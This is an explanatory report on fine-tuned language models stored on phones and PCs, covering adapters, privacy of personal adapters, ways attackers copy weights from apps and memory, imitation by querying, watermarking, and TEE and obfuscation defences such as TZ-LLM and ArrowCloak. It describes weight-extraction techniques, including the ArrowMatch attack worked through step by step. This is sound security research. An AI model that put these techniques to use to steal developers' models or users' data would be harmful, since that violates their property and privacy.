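# Fine-tuned AI models stored on users' devices: privacy, security and control of updates and inference

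## What is stored on the device, and who has a claim on it

On-device AI means running a trained model on a person's own phone, laptop or browser instead of on a company's servers. Phones have done this for years with small models that each do one job. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) counted 320 model files on a single virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, for tasks such as filtering text messages, ranking search results and managing the battery. More recently, these devices have also begun to store general language models, which write, summarise and answer questions. Companies also fine-tune these models, which means training them further for a narrower purpose.

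A model that runs on a user's device works without a network connection, and what the user types need not be sent to a server. But a company that runs a model on its own servers keeps the only copy, and it can monitor how people use the model or switch it off. Once the model is a file on users' devices, anyone with enough access to one of those devices can try to copy the file, use it for another purpose, replace it with another model, or extract information about the people whose data was used to train it. The company wants to control its model, while the user wants to control the device and its data, and a measure that serves one of these interests often harms the other.

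### Weights and adapters

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of calculations, and weights (also called parameters), which are the learned numbers used in those calculations. During training, a program feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the finished model. The device turns a prompt into numbers, uses the weights to calculate the next piece of text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model on any machine with enough memory.

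Training a language model from scratch takes far more data and computing power than most app makers have, so they start with a base model, a general model that someone else has trained. Fine-tuning it takes much less of both. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app makers, suggests 100 to 1,000 examples to teach a basic task and 5,000 or more for a complex one.

If fine-tuning changes every weight, the result is a second model as large as the first, which is a poor fit for a phone that already holds one. The usual way round this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself, and that two thin matrices could therefore express it. A matrix here is a grid of weights. Take one such grid W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two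 new matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where the number r, the rank, is small. The adapted model then uses

W + BA

wherever the base model used W. (In practice a constant also scales the product BA.) B starts out as all zeros, so BA is zero too, and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. Training moves only A and B. Together they make up the adapter.

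A 3072 by 3072 matrix has 9,437,184 weights. At rank 16, A and B each have 3072 × 16 = 49,152 weights, for a total of 98,304, or about 1% of the original. The share is often lower across a whole model, because developers may adapt only some of the matrices. In the largest case Hu and colleagues tried, the 175-billion-weight model GPT-3, the file for one task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

A developer can deliver the result in two forms. In the first, the adapter remains a separate small file that the device combines with the base model when it runs, so one base model can serve many apps, each with its own adapter. In the second, the developer adds BA to W before shipping, which gives one full-size model with no separate adapter. The choice affects who can claim what. With separate files, one company may own the base model and another the adapter, and the adapter is of little use without the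 matching base. A merged model works on its own, but anyone with both the merged matrix and the original W can subtract W to recover the adapter's contribution, apart from rounding.

Device makers commonly round a model's weights to save space, a technique called quantisation. Servers often use 16 bits per weight, and at that size a model with 3 billion weights takes 6 GB. Using 4 bits per weight cuts that to roughly a quarter. Apple (2025) went as low as 2 bits per weight in the previous generation of its on-device model.

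### Three kinds of fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuned weights on a device can come from the platform vendor (the company behind the operating system or browser), from the maker of an app, or from training on one user's data, usually on that user's own device. This last kind is called a personal adapter. The three kinds differ in whose data shaped them and in who would object if a stranger obtained a copy.

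The vendors' models are the most widespread. In 2026 Apple presented its current family of five models, developed with Google. Two of them run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, too many for a phone's working memory, so the device keeps the full set in flash storage and loads only the 1 to 4 billion that each request needs. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists Macs and the iPhone 17 Pro, Max and Air as due to get the larger model in fall 2026. Apple fine-tuned both models itself after the general training and says it used none of its users' private personal data or interactions at any stage.

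Chrome automatically downloads Google's Gemini Nano. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) describes variants with about 2 billion and 4 billion weights and explains that the browser chooses between them by testing the speed of the graphics processor. According to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026), the installed models take up around 4 GB. Google also ships adapters, such as the set of LoRA weights that Chrome's proofreading function applies to Gemini Nano. The Windows equivalent is Phi Silica, which had 3.3 billion weights when Microsoft announced it, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Unveils Phi Silica*. Microsoft built it for Copilot+ PCs, laptops with a dedicated AI processor, and has since extended it to ordinary PCs with a suitable graphics card.

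App makers can add their own adapter to such a model. Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* explains how to train one and apply it at inference, and Microsoft (2025) used the method in Learning Zone, an education app. Apple's adapters take about 160 MB each, and each one fits a single version of the base model. The app maker hosts them on a server, and the user's device downloads the one that matches its base model. But Apple's training toolkit does not work with version 27 of its operating systems, so app makers now seem to have less scope to add adapters on Apple devices than on Windows.

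An app maker can instead ship a whole model. *Gemma on Android* (Mayol, 2026) describes fine-tuning Gemma, whose weights Google publishes openly, for an app that lists the foods in a photo of a plate. The fine-tuned model ran on a Pixel 8 Pro. Google's ready-made phone version of one current Gemma model is about 2.6 GB. This approach requires no access to the platform vendor's model, but the app maker has to deliver several gigabytes to each user. The training data for either form can be anything the app maker has collected, including customers' records.

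Personal adapters are still mostly confined to research. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) write in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* that the language models on today's phones do not learn from the messages and emails stored beside them, and that every user gets identical weights. Vendors offer more than one model size, however, so the weights are identical only within a given class of hardware. These models are personalised by placing some of the user's records in the prompt when a request is made. Small single-purpose models are a partial exception. Agyemang and colleagues found three families of them on Apple devices, none of them language models, with a built-in facility for retraining on the device, but did not observe any retraining. One family predicts interactions, another predicts streaming bandwidth, and the third predicts whether the user will engage with a widget.

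### Training on the phone itself

Hardware used to be the obstacle to personal adapters, but it is now a much smaller one. Geyko and colleagues trained complete adapters on an iPhone 17 Pro, using an open model of 3 billion weights at 4-bit precision, about the size of Apple's smaller on-device model. They first taught the model the task by training an adapter on a server with many people's records and merging it into the base model. They then trained a second, personal adapter of rank 8 on the phone, in three passes over one user's history.

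The run took 1.74 hours and used 47% of a battery charge for a history of 405 product reviews. Time and battery use grew in step with the amount of text. A history of 550 reviews used 80% of a charge, and one of 987 drained a full battery just over halfway through. The phone heated up within minutes and slowed to about half its initial speed, and no schedule of pauses recovered the lost time. iOS also cut off access to the graphics processor whenever the app left the foreground, so the screen had to stay on throughout.

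Geyko and colleagues tested the adapters' quality on a different, lighter task, in which the model predicts the tag a user would give a film. The test covered 100 users with a median of 36 records each, and the phone took a median of three minutes to train each adapter. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 48.6% with phone-trained adapters and from 36.1% to 48.8% with server-trained ones. The finding that phone-trained adapters match server-trained ones rests on this one task, because the two-hour runs on product reviews measured only the resources that training used. Averaged per user, the gain was only about 3 points, because most of the benefit went to a few people with long histories. On the six other tasks, which the team ran only on a server, personal adapters helped a little or not at all.

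As a control, Geyko and colleagues also gave each user an adapter trained on somebody else's history. It raised accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 12.7 for the user's own adapter. Most of the benefit of a user's own adapter was therefore specific to that person, so an adapter that works this way must hold some information about its user.

Google researchers Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) say in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* that training on phones is generally computationally infeasible for the best on-device models. They note that a high-end phone has 12 to 16 GB of memory for all its tasks, and that one representative model's weights take up 3.2 GB even at 4 bits. The iPhone result shows that their claim is too strong for a model of 3 billion weights, whose training peaked at 4.1 GB. The claim seems about right for larger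 models. When Geyko and colleagues tried a model of 8 billion weights, iOS shut the app down at text lengths that nearly all the records exceeded. Training that occupies the phone for two hours with the screen on is also not yet practical for a vendor to enable for everyone.

Augenstein and colleagues propose to avoid training on the device by using a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. The company trains it once, off the device, on data from many users. On the phone, the existing language model condenses examples of the user's writing into a list of numbers that characterises the user, and a set of small networks turns that list into the A and B matrices of an adapter. Both steps are inference, which phones handle well. The user ends up with a small file, computed from private text, that personalises the model much as a trained adapter would. A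 vendor could thus introduce personal adapters without solving the battery problem.

### Four powers over stored weights

"Having" a model on a device can mean several things, and it helps to separate four powers.

- **Reading** the weights means getting the numbers themselves, in a form that would work on another machine.
- **Running** them means feeding in a prompt and getting the output.
- **Replacing** them means putting other weights in their place, whether as an update or as sabotage.
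- **Deleting** them means removing them from the device.

A party can hold one of these without the others. A web page can run Gemini Nano through Chrome's programming interface without receiving the model's weights. On Windows, Microsoft requires app makers to obtain a token before they can call Phi Silica, and Apple requires its permission, which it calls an entitlement, before an app can deploy an adapter. Who controls deletion can vary even within one product. According to Microsoft's transparency note for Phi Silica, users of ordinary PCs remove the model through the Windows settings, while the system manages it on Copilot+ PCs. Reading is the most far-reaching of the four, because a party with a usable copy can run it elsewhere indefinitely, and no later update or deletion on the original device will affect that copy.

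Seven parties come up again and again. The table sets out the usual position on an unmodified device.

| Party | Usual powers | What the party may seek beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| User | Run the model through the features built on it; sometimes delete it | Refuse a replacement; move a personal adapter to a new phone, or delete it for good |
| Device owner, where this is someone else, such as an employer | Switch the model off or delete it through management settings | Read or run an adapter trained on an employee's work |
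| Developer of an app or adapter | Run and replace its own weights | Stop others from reading them; withdraw them after release |
| Platform vendor | Replace and delete its own model; decide which apps may run it | Stop others from reading it |
| Other apps | Run a shared model through an official interface | Read or run another app's adapter |
| Thief | None while the device's protections hold | Read the weights, for their commercial value or for what they reveal about the user |
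| Investigator, such as a police examiner | Whatever the law and the available tools allow | Read or run a personal adapter as evidence; prevent its deletion |

The distinction between user and owner hardly matters on a private phone, where they are the same person, but it does on a work laptop. Chrome, for instance, removes its model when an enterprise policy disables the feature, even if the user wants to keep it. Apps also share models by design, because vendors want a single large file to serve all of them. Microsoft, for example, distributes its local models itself and shares them across apps.

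Claims overlap most on a personal adapter. The user supplied the records and the power to train on them, an app maker wrote the training program, and a third company made the base model that the adapter needs to work. Each has some grounds for wanting a say in who can read the adapter or when it is deleted.

### The argument that the data never leaves the device

People who favour local models usually cite privacy as a reason. Mayol wants Gemma on the phone so that "your data never leaves the device". Microsoft says in its transparency note that Phi Silica "supports user privacy by keeping prompts and responses local". *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 studies of attacks and defences, goes further and states that local inference gives users "direct control over both the model and the data".

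As an argument that a fine-tuned model is private, this needs three premises:

1. Training and inference both happen on the device.
2. The weights stay on the device.
3. The weights reveal nothing about the user's data to anyone who can reach them.

Microsoft's sentence covers only prompts and responses, which is the inference half of the first premise. That is enough for the models people have on their phones today, which never learn from their users, but not for a model with a personal adapter, because the adapter is made from the user's data and stays in storage after the prompt and response are gone.

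The premises also apply differently to the other kinds of weights. When an app maker trains an adapter on customers' records and sends it to every user, the training happens off their devices and the weights are deliberately distributed. The first two premises are therefore false for those customers, and their privacy depends entirely on the third.

With a personal adapter, the first premise can hold in full. The second holds until the adapter is backed up, moved to a new phone or taken by someone who has broken into the device. The third is the hardest to judge because it depends largely on what else the attacker can read. Someone who can already open the user's messages learns little from an adapter trained on them. The adapter adds risk when it is easier to reach than the messages were, or when the user has deleted the messages but kept the adapter.

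## How model weights can be copied from a device

Weight extraction means obtaining a usable copy of a model's weights without the developer's permission. An adversary might copy the whole file from storage or piece it together from the device's memory, and either copy behaves like the original. In imitation, the adversary sends the model questions, collects the answers and trains another model to answer in the same way, without ever seeing the original weights. The new model has its own weights and resembles the original only on the kinds of question the adversary asked. Researchers often call both methods "model extraction", so a report that someone extracted a model from a phone may refer to either.

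In most of this research, the attacker is a customer using their own phone. When a developer sends the same weights to every user, an attacker can install the app instead of stealing someone else's phone.

### From download to processor

Some developers pack the model into the app. An adversary can then download the app package from a store, unpack it on a computer and look for the model file, without needing a phone. Other developers have the app fetch the model after installation. Encrypting the connection keeps out eavesdroppers on the network, but the person using the device still receives the file.

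The operating system stops other apps from reading the stored model file, and the phone's storage encryption protects it if someone steals the locked phone. Neither measure stops an owner who has jailbroken or rooted the phone (removed the operating system's restrictions), because the phone decrypts its storage for whoever controls it. A developer can therefore encrypt the model file separately. Decryption is fast for a small model. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) decrypted a 1 MB model on a Pixel 6 in 0.02 seconds in *SoK*, a systematic review that also tested published attacks and defences. But the app needs the key, and some developers have shipped it inside the app package, where an adversary can find it. If the app fetches the key from a server instead, the adversary's copy will fetch it too.

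File encryption does not protect a model's weights while the model runs, because in practice the processor needs them decrypted to calculate an answer. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but Nayan and colleagues judge them far from practical for real apps. The app therefore puts decrypted weights into working memory, where someone who controls the operating system can read them. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a loan app that encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted that too. Sun and colleagues still found the decrypted models in memory. Many apps also failed to wipe the weights after use. In 12 of the 15 cases listed in the paper, the researchers captured the model just as the app released the memory.

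A language model's weights are probably more exposed in memory than those of the small models in that study. Most language models use all their weights for every new piece of text, so gigabytes of decrypted weights stay in memory while the user is chatting. Apple's larger on-device model is an exception, since a single snapshot of memory would contain only the weights loaded for the current request.

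Many devices pass a model's calculations to an accelerator, such as a graphics processor, to run them faster. In a PC with a separate graphics card, the weights travel over a connection between the main processor and the card. Nayan and colleagues describe an attack called Hermes that rebuilt a whole model from unencrypted traffic on that connection. Phones usually have the accelerator on the main chip, so there is less exposed traffic to intercept. Other attacks use measurements of timing, power use or electromagnetic radiation. Many of these recover only the architecture, which is already public if the developer fine-tuned a published model such as Gemma. They are also fragile. When Nayan and colleagues tried one on models from real apps, it failed because the log files were incompatible.

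File encryption alone cannot hide the decrypted weights from the phone's owner. The main ways to hide them are to keep them in a trusted execution environment (an isolated area of the processor that even the operating system cannot read) or to scramble them so that a copy is useless by itself.

### How often apps protect their models

Three studies have counted unprotected models in Android apps and then tried to recover the protected ones. Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. Their program searched each package for machine-learning software and model files, and classed a file as encrypted if its contents looked almost perfectly random. They then ran 82 apps with encrypted models on their own phones and searched the memory. Nayan and colleagues repeated both steps on about 210,000 apps from 2020 onwards, which contained 16,500 models, about 3,000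 of them distinct. In *THEMIS*, the most recent count, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched 63,121 Google Play apps in categories suited to image recognition and found 403 with models in TFLite, a Google format for phones.

| Study | Models without encryption | Encrypted models recovered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | In 602 of 1,468 apps with models (41%) | 18 of the 29 that the researchers got to run (62%) |
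| Nayan and colleagues | 34% of distinct models; 49% counting every copy | None of 10 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,345 of 1,366 models (98%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |

(Sun and colleagues print 66% for their recovery rate, but 18 of 29 is 62%.)

The reported shares of unencrypted models differ partly because the studies searched different app stores. Sun and colleagues found that only 26% of the Google Play apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% in the larger Chinese store. Huang and colleagues searched only Google Play and relied on standard file names, so they may have missed models that developers had disguised. Nayan and colleagues found that the unprotected share rose between 2020 and 2023. When Sun and colleagues warned 12 large companies that their models were leaking, five replied, and two of the five said they had no practical way to protect the models.

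Recovery rates range from zero to 90%, mostly depending on whether the researchers could get an app to load its model. Nayan and colleagues failed with all 10 apps because the apps blocked their tools, never started the relevant function, or asked for a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. A customer who already has the right bank account would not face most of these obstacles, so this result is poor evidence that encryption works. Sun and colleagues met the same obstacles but left those apps out of their rate. They succeeded with 18 of the 82 apps they chose, or 22%. The rate also depends on technique. Sun and colleagues' method recovered only 7 of the 21 encrypted models in the 2025 study, while Huang and colleagues recovered 19 by also tracing the app's calls while it ran.

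All of this concerns small models. The ones that Sun and colleagues list ranged from 60 KB to 20 MB and did jobs such as tracking faces or reading identity cards. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) say in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on mobile AI, that security research is still mostly about vision and that language models are unexplored, so there is no comparable count for apps that ship language models. The survey also calls model theft "far from trivial", because developers may use their own encryption and software for running models. That is less reassuring for an app maker who fine-tunes Gemma and ships it in a standard format. The counts also don't describe the models of Apple, Google or Microsoft, which control the operating system and can use protections that an ordinary app maker cannot.

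### Imitation through questions

To train an imitation of a model, someone needs only to be able to use it. A phone's model answers slowly, and rounding its weights to 4 or 8 bits makes its answers slightly noisier. In *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes imitation harder, using Qwen, a family of open models. With a limit of 1,000 questions to a model with 7 billion weights, they used the answers to train one with 1.7 billion. To avoid near-duplicate questions, they sorted a public set of instructions into 100 groups by meaning and had a larger model write ten new questions for each group.

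The researchers scored the models with BERTScore, which rates how close two texts are in meaning. The smaller model scored 81.4 before training and 84.4 after training on the specially written questions, compared with 84.2 for the original. It is unclear how much the special questions helped, because the paper gives two different results for training on ordinary questions in what appears to be the same set-up. A score of 83.8 would make the advantage only 0.6 points, while 78.0 would mean that training on ordinary questions made the smaller model worse than it was before training.

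The scores are also weak evidence of copying. If the test had compared the original with its own answers, it should have scored close to 100, so the comparison must be with reference answers from a dataset. The smaller model got better at producing those answers, which does not show that it behaves like the original. Ding and colleagues note that their method does not recover weights, and they accessed the models through a server interface, not on phones. The experiment does support their more modest point that rounding is no defence, because rounding barely changed the original's scores and the smaller model still learned from the rounded model's answers.

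A narrow fine-tuned model may be easier to imitate than a general one. Going by Apple's advice for basic tasks, an adversary who collects 1,000 answers from a narrow model may have as many examples as its developer started with. Nayan and colleagues doubt that imitation is practical on devices, since even an efficient attack might take 10,000 questions, which would noticeably increase power use and give the developer a chance to detect and stop it. These obstacles would matter on a server or somebody else's phone, but an adversary can keep their own phone plugged in and offline, where the developer cannot detect the attack.

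### What a copy gives its holder

The most obvious gain for a thief is avoiding the cost of developing a model. Sun and colleagues estimated that a thief could save about $772,000 on one typical vision model, including $725,000 for a year's salary for five engineers. A licence, the legitimate alternative, cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which presents a way to run language models in protected hardware on phones, puts the cost of developing such models in the millions. An adapter costs much less to train, and most of its value may lie in its training data.

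Someone who has copied a model can also fine-tune it further, remove its refusals or build it into another product. Software that runs models on phones often cannot train them, but the 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues describes tools that convert such models back into a trainable form. An attacker can also test inputs on the copy until one fools it, then use that input against everyone who has the original. Sun and colleagues found 81 apps containing the same model for checking that a live person, not a photo, was in front of the camera. An input that fools the model in one app will probably fool it in the others.

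Finally, someone with a copy of the weights can search them for traces of the training data. People can attempt this just by querying the model, but with a copy they can also examine its internal calculations and run as many tests as they like.

Stolen vision models are sometimes hard to use because the thief does not know what input format they need or what their outputs mean. This is mostly not a problem with language models, because their inputs and outputs are text. A thief who takes an adapter will find the base model it needs on the same device.

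A developer who puts a model on phones gives any attacker a copy of the encrypted weights, which the attacker can try to decrypt in private for months. The attacker needs to succeed only once, because every user has the same file. The 18 models that Sun and colleagues recovered were used in 347 apps. If a model ran in a data centre instead, a customer could try to imitate it, but to get the weights they would have to break into the developer's systems or recruit an insider. The developer would hold the keys and could watch for intruders or unusually large transfers.

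### Watermarks as proof of ownership

A watermark helps a developer show that a suspected model is a copy of theirs, but it does not prevent copying. Usually the developer alters the model so that it gives a particular wrong answer whenever the input contains a secret mark, such as a small square in the corner of a picture. If a rival's app gives the same wrong answer to marked pictures far more often than chance would explain, the rival probably copied the model. The developer can run this test even if the rival has encrypted the copy.

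Few app makers know how to add a watermark, so Huang and colleagues designed THEMIS for app stores to use on finished apps. THEMIS takes the model out of the app, rebuilds it in an editable form, calculates new values for some of the weights and puts the altered model back. After comparing 100 watermarked models with 100 clean ones, the team decided that giving the secret answer for at least 40% of marked inputs would count as proof.

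In laboratory tests on image models, when the store had plenty of suitable pictures, the watermarked models gave the secret answer to 93% to 99% of marked inputs and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on normal ones. When the store had no list of the categories that the model recognises and had to generate its own pictures, the rate was still at least 80%, but accuracy fell by as much as 12.8 percentage points. One of the real apps with no such list recognises skin cancers, where a loss that large would be hard to accept.

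THEMIS worked on 327 of the 403 real apps (81.14%), meaning that they still ran after the change and gave the expected answer to a marked input. The team did not look for stolen copies, so this figure does not measure how often THEMIS detects theft. The failures came from apps that would not run after being repackaged and from encrypted models that the tool could not extract. THEMIS is therefore most likely to fail for developers who already protect their apps.

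The watermark survived when the team trained imitations of the marked models, because the imitations learned the secret answer too. The team did not test whether it survives fine-tuning or pruning (removing weights that have little effect), on the grounds that models on devices are read-only. But THEMIS itself makes such models writable, and a thief could do the same. This is a serious gap for language models, because fine-tuning is one of the first things a thief would want to do with one. The team tested only two text models, both of which classify text rather than generate it.

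A thief can also interfere with the watermark evidence without changing the weights, for instance by using an app that filters the model's inputs and outputs. A watermark is useless against someone who never offers the copy to others, and a person who steals a model to search it for customers' records has no reason to offer it.

### Whether extraction matters for small models

One argument that developers need not worry much about copying is that models that fit on a phone are weak compared with those on servers, and anyone can download open models of similar size for free. A company that wants a general assistant with a few billion weights can legally use Gemma, so it has little reason to steal Gemini Nano. If that is right, researchers have put too much effort into preventing theft. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a quarter of the attack papers in their review concerned intellectual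 property, mainly model theft, compared with half of the defences.

This seems mostly right for general base models, at least financially. It is much less convincing for fine-tuned weights, because their value to a thief lies in what they learned from the developer's data, which an open model of the same size lacks. The stakes can also be high when the file is small. One of the models that Sun and colleagues recovered took up 160 KB, and it checked for a live person in an app with 300 million downloads.

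When the base model is open, a thief can subtract its weights from those of a merged model to isolate the changes made by fine-tuning. The 2026 survey also describes ArrowMatch, an attack that recovers scrambled private weights by comparing them with the public model they came from.

Stealing the adapter of a fine-tuned model saves a rival very little work if the task is simple and the rival could gather similar examples in a week. The models worth protecting are those trained on data that would be hard to replace or harmful to expose, and those that control access to something, such as a bank account.

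A personal adapter has almost no resale value, though no open model can substitute for it. It exists only on one person's phone and perhaps in a backup, so an adversary cannot get it by installing an app. They have to break into the phone or reach the backup, and anyone who does that is probably after information about the phone's owner.

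## Keeping weights secret with secure hardware and obfuscation

A phone's owner who takes over the operating system can read decrypted weights in ordinary memory, but not in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from the rest of the device. If a program decrypts and runs the model entirely inside the TEE, the owner can get the encrypted file and the model's answers, but not the weights.

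### What a TEE isolates

On phones with Arm chips, the usual TEE is TrustZone, which gives the processor two states. The ordinary operating system and the user's apps run in the non-secure state, while a much smaller operating system and a few approved programs run in the secure state. The hardware prevents software in the non-secure state from reading secure memory. It also controls which other parts of the chip, such as an accelerator, can access that memory directly.

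A TEE also gives developers somewhere to keep the decryption key, which many apps have had to leave where the device's owner could find it. In *TZ-LLM*'s design, the phone stores the model's key encrypted. Only the secure operating system can decrypt the key, and it gives the key only to the program that runs the model.

This protection holds only if the chip works as designed, the phone checks at start-up that it is loading the genuine secure software, and that software has no bug that an attacker can exploit from outside. A TEE isolates a program but does not fix its bugs, so it cannot protect the weights if someone can trick the program that runs the model into revealing them.

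Language models fit badly into TrustZone because it was designed for much smaller programs. It can protect only eight regions of memory, and each must be one unbroken block, so phones usually reserve secure memory at start-up. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 8 GB at 8 bits per weight. Few phones could give that up permanently, since even the best-equipped have only 24 GB. Phones could instead reserve the memory for each request, but this is slow. In a test with Llama 3, an open model of that size, the preparation took 11.6 seconds. Setting up the software took 2.3 seconds, clearing a large enough block of memory took up to 4.2, and decryption took 0.9. Most of the rest was spent reading the file from storage.

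The lack of an accelerator is a bigger problem. Phones normally assign the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip component for running models, to the ordinary operating system, so a program in the TEE can use only the main processor. With this limitation, the same model took 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens (word fragments). Some systems save memory by loading the model into the TEE one slice at a time, but *Amulet* (2025) notes that constantly moving data in and out can slow inference by orders of magnitude.

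### Running the whole model under TrustZone

*TZ-LLM* keeps the entire model inside the TEE and addresses both problems. Its threat model assumes an attacker who wants the weights, or intermediate results that would help to reconstruct them. The attacker may control the ordinary operating system, every app and any device that can access memory directly, and may feed false information to the secure software.

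A language model uses its weights in a fixed order, layer by layer, so the system shortens the wait by preparing the next layer while the processor works on the current one. It allocates memory, reads the encrypted weights into it, blocks the ordinary operating system from accessing it, and only then decrypts the weights. If several tasks compete for the main processor, calculations that are ready to run go first, followed by preparation of the earliest missing layer. After the answer, the system frees the memory, starting with the last layer. If the phone has enough memory to spare, the first layers stay decrypted in secure memory so that the next request can start on them immediately.

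Sharing the NPU was harder. The software that operates it on the test device has about 60,000 lines of code, and moving all of it into the TEE would give attackers far more to exploit. *TZ-LLM* therefore splits the software. The ordinary operating system still schedules jobs and manages power, while about 1,000 lines of code inside the TEE take control of the NPU for each protected job, check that the job is genuine and in the right order, and block all other access until it finishes.

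The team tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights and compared the system with three alternatives. The ranges for the first word come from realistic chat, summarisation and phone-control tasks.

| Compared with | Wait for the first word | Speed of the remaining text |
|---|---|---|
| A simple TEE version without the NPU | 76% to 91% shorter | 1% to 23% faster |
| An unprotected model, loaded from storage for each request | 5% to 28% longer | 1% to 5% slower |
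| An unprotected model already in memory | 8% to 21% longer on two sets of tasks; overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on chats with short prompts | 1% to 5% slower |

The design performs worst when compared with a model already in memory, and that comparison matters for an assistant that people use all day. A short prompt requires too little calculation to mask the loading time. Keeping more weights in secure memory would help, but it would use memory that the design was meant to save. The tests ran on a development board with a solid-state drive, so loading times on a phone may differ.

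The design is less suited to models that need only some of their weights for a given request, because it loads all of them. Apple's larger on-device model is one of these and would probably lose much of its advantage.

*TZ-LLM* leaves several attacks out of its threat model. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so someone with the right equipment could read the weights directly from the memory chips. *TZ-LLM* also excludes side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing. It adds two of its own, because the ordinary operating system can see the size of each block of weights and the length of each NPU job. These may reveal the model's architecture but not its weights. The design also trusts the whole program that runs the model, which is based on the open-source llama.cpp. If an attacker took over that program, the TEE would still protect the phone's other secrets, but not the weights.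 The phone's owner could also still imitate the model by asking it questions and using its answers.

### Disguising the weights for an untrusted processor

A more efficient design uses the TEE for only a small part of the work. Multiplying by the weights accounts for about two-thirds of a language model's calculations, according to *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The TEE can disguise the weights and then send those multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor, which is fast but can be observed by the phone's owner.

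Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W. The TEE gives the graphics processor a disguised matrix, the processor multiplies X by it, and the TEE corrects the result to get XW. The obvious disguise is to add a different secret random number to every weight. If R is the matrix of random numbers, the processor returns X(W + R), and the TEE subtracts XR. This hides the weights well. However, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so the TEE saves no work by using the graphics processor.

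Practical schemes therefore need obfuscation that the TEE can undo with far less computation, which requires the obfuscation to have some regular structure. The attacks of the past two years have all exploited that structure.

Researchers keep trying because these schemes are faster than running the whole model in the TEE. *LoRO*, a 2025 scheme of this type, reported an average delay of 1.49 times the baseline, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE. The gap was smaller in Wang and colleagues' tests on a PC with Intel's TEE, SGX. A model with 1.5 billion weights took 23.3 seconds per input entirely inside the TEE, 6.4 seconds with their own method of disguising the weights, and 4.3 seconds when the weights left the TEE undisguised.

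### Why directions give the weights away

In the usual disguise, the TEE multiplies each column of W by a separate secret number and then shuffles the columns. To correct the result, it only has to divide by the same numbers and restore the order. Wang and colleagues reviewed eight earlier schemes and found that seven relied mainly on scaling, shuffling or both. The exception, GroupCover, mixes columns together, which takes the TEE much more work to undo.

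Scaling changes a weight vector's length and shuffling changes its place in the list, but neither changes its direction. Fine-tuning barely changes the direction either. Because most developers fine-tune a published base model, an attacker can compare the directions of the obfuscated vectors with those in the published model.

Suppose a layer in the public base model has just two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Fine-tuning changes them to the private weights (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). The TEE multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 0.5, then swaps them. The attacker sees (0.05, 0.5) and (3, 0.3), and compares each with the public vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

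| Exposed vector | Similarity to (1, 0) | Similarity to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.5) | 0.0995 | 0.995 |
| (3, 0.3) | 0.995 | 0.0995 |

The attacker easily spots the swap, puts the vectors back in order, and guesses that each private vector is about as long as its public counterpart. Shrinking (3, 0.3) to length 1 gives (0.995, 0.0995), which is within half a percent of the private (1, 0.1). The attacker has now recovered the change that fine-tuning made, which was the only secret in the layer.

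Real models are just as easy to match. Wang and colleagues measured cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) in three models. On average, a fine-tuned vector was 0.0006 from its public original and 0.80 from the next closest candidate. Their attack, ArrowMatch, matches vectors by cosine distance and estimates their lengths. It then briefly trains the resulting model on answers from the protected model, using less than 1% as many examples as the developer had. ArrowMatch recovered more than 99% of the hidden order against all five schemes they tested.

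On a food-recognition task, the copy taken from a model with shuffled weights was 85.6% accurate. An attacker with the unprotected weights reached 91.5%, and one with only the public base and the same few answers reached 36.3%. The attack worked equally well on models fine-tuned with LoRA. One of the five schemes, TSQP, trains the private model to differ from its base in order to make matching harder. This training made little difference, because a model that moves too far from its base loses accuracy.

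### ArrowCloak and its shared mask

The same paper proposed a remedy called ArrowCloak, which turns the arrows as well. The TEE adds up the layer's private vectors, each multiplied by a secret whole number, to get one mask vector v. It then replaces each private vector w with

p·w + q·v

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from vector to vector, and shuffles the results. To correct the graphics processor's answer, the TEE has to multiply the input by v, but that is one vector instead of a whole matrix.

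In the small example, let v be the first private vector plus twice the second, so v = (1.2, 2.1). With p = 1 and q = 3, the private vector (1, 0.1) becomes (4.6, 6.4). Its similarity is now 0.58 to its true original, (1, 0), and 0.81 to (0, 1), so ArrowMatch would pair it with the wrong one. On real models, ArrowMatch's copies were on average only 10% more accurate than those an attacker could make without the exposed weights.

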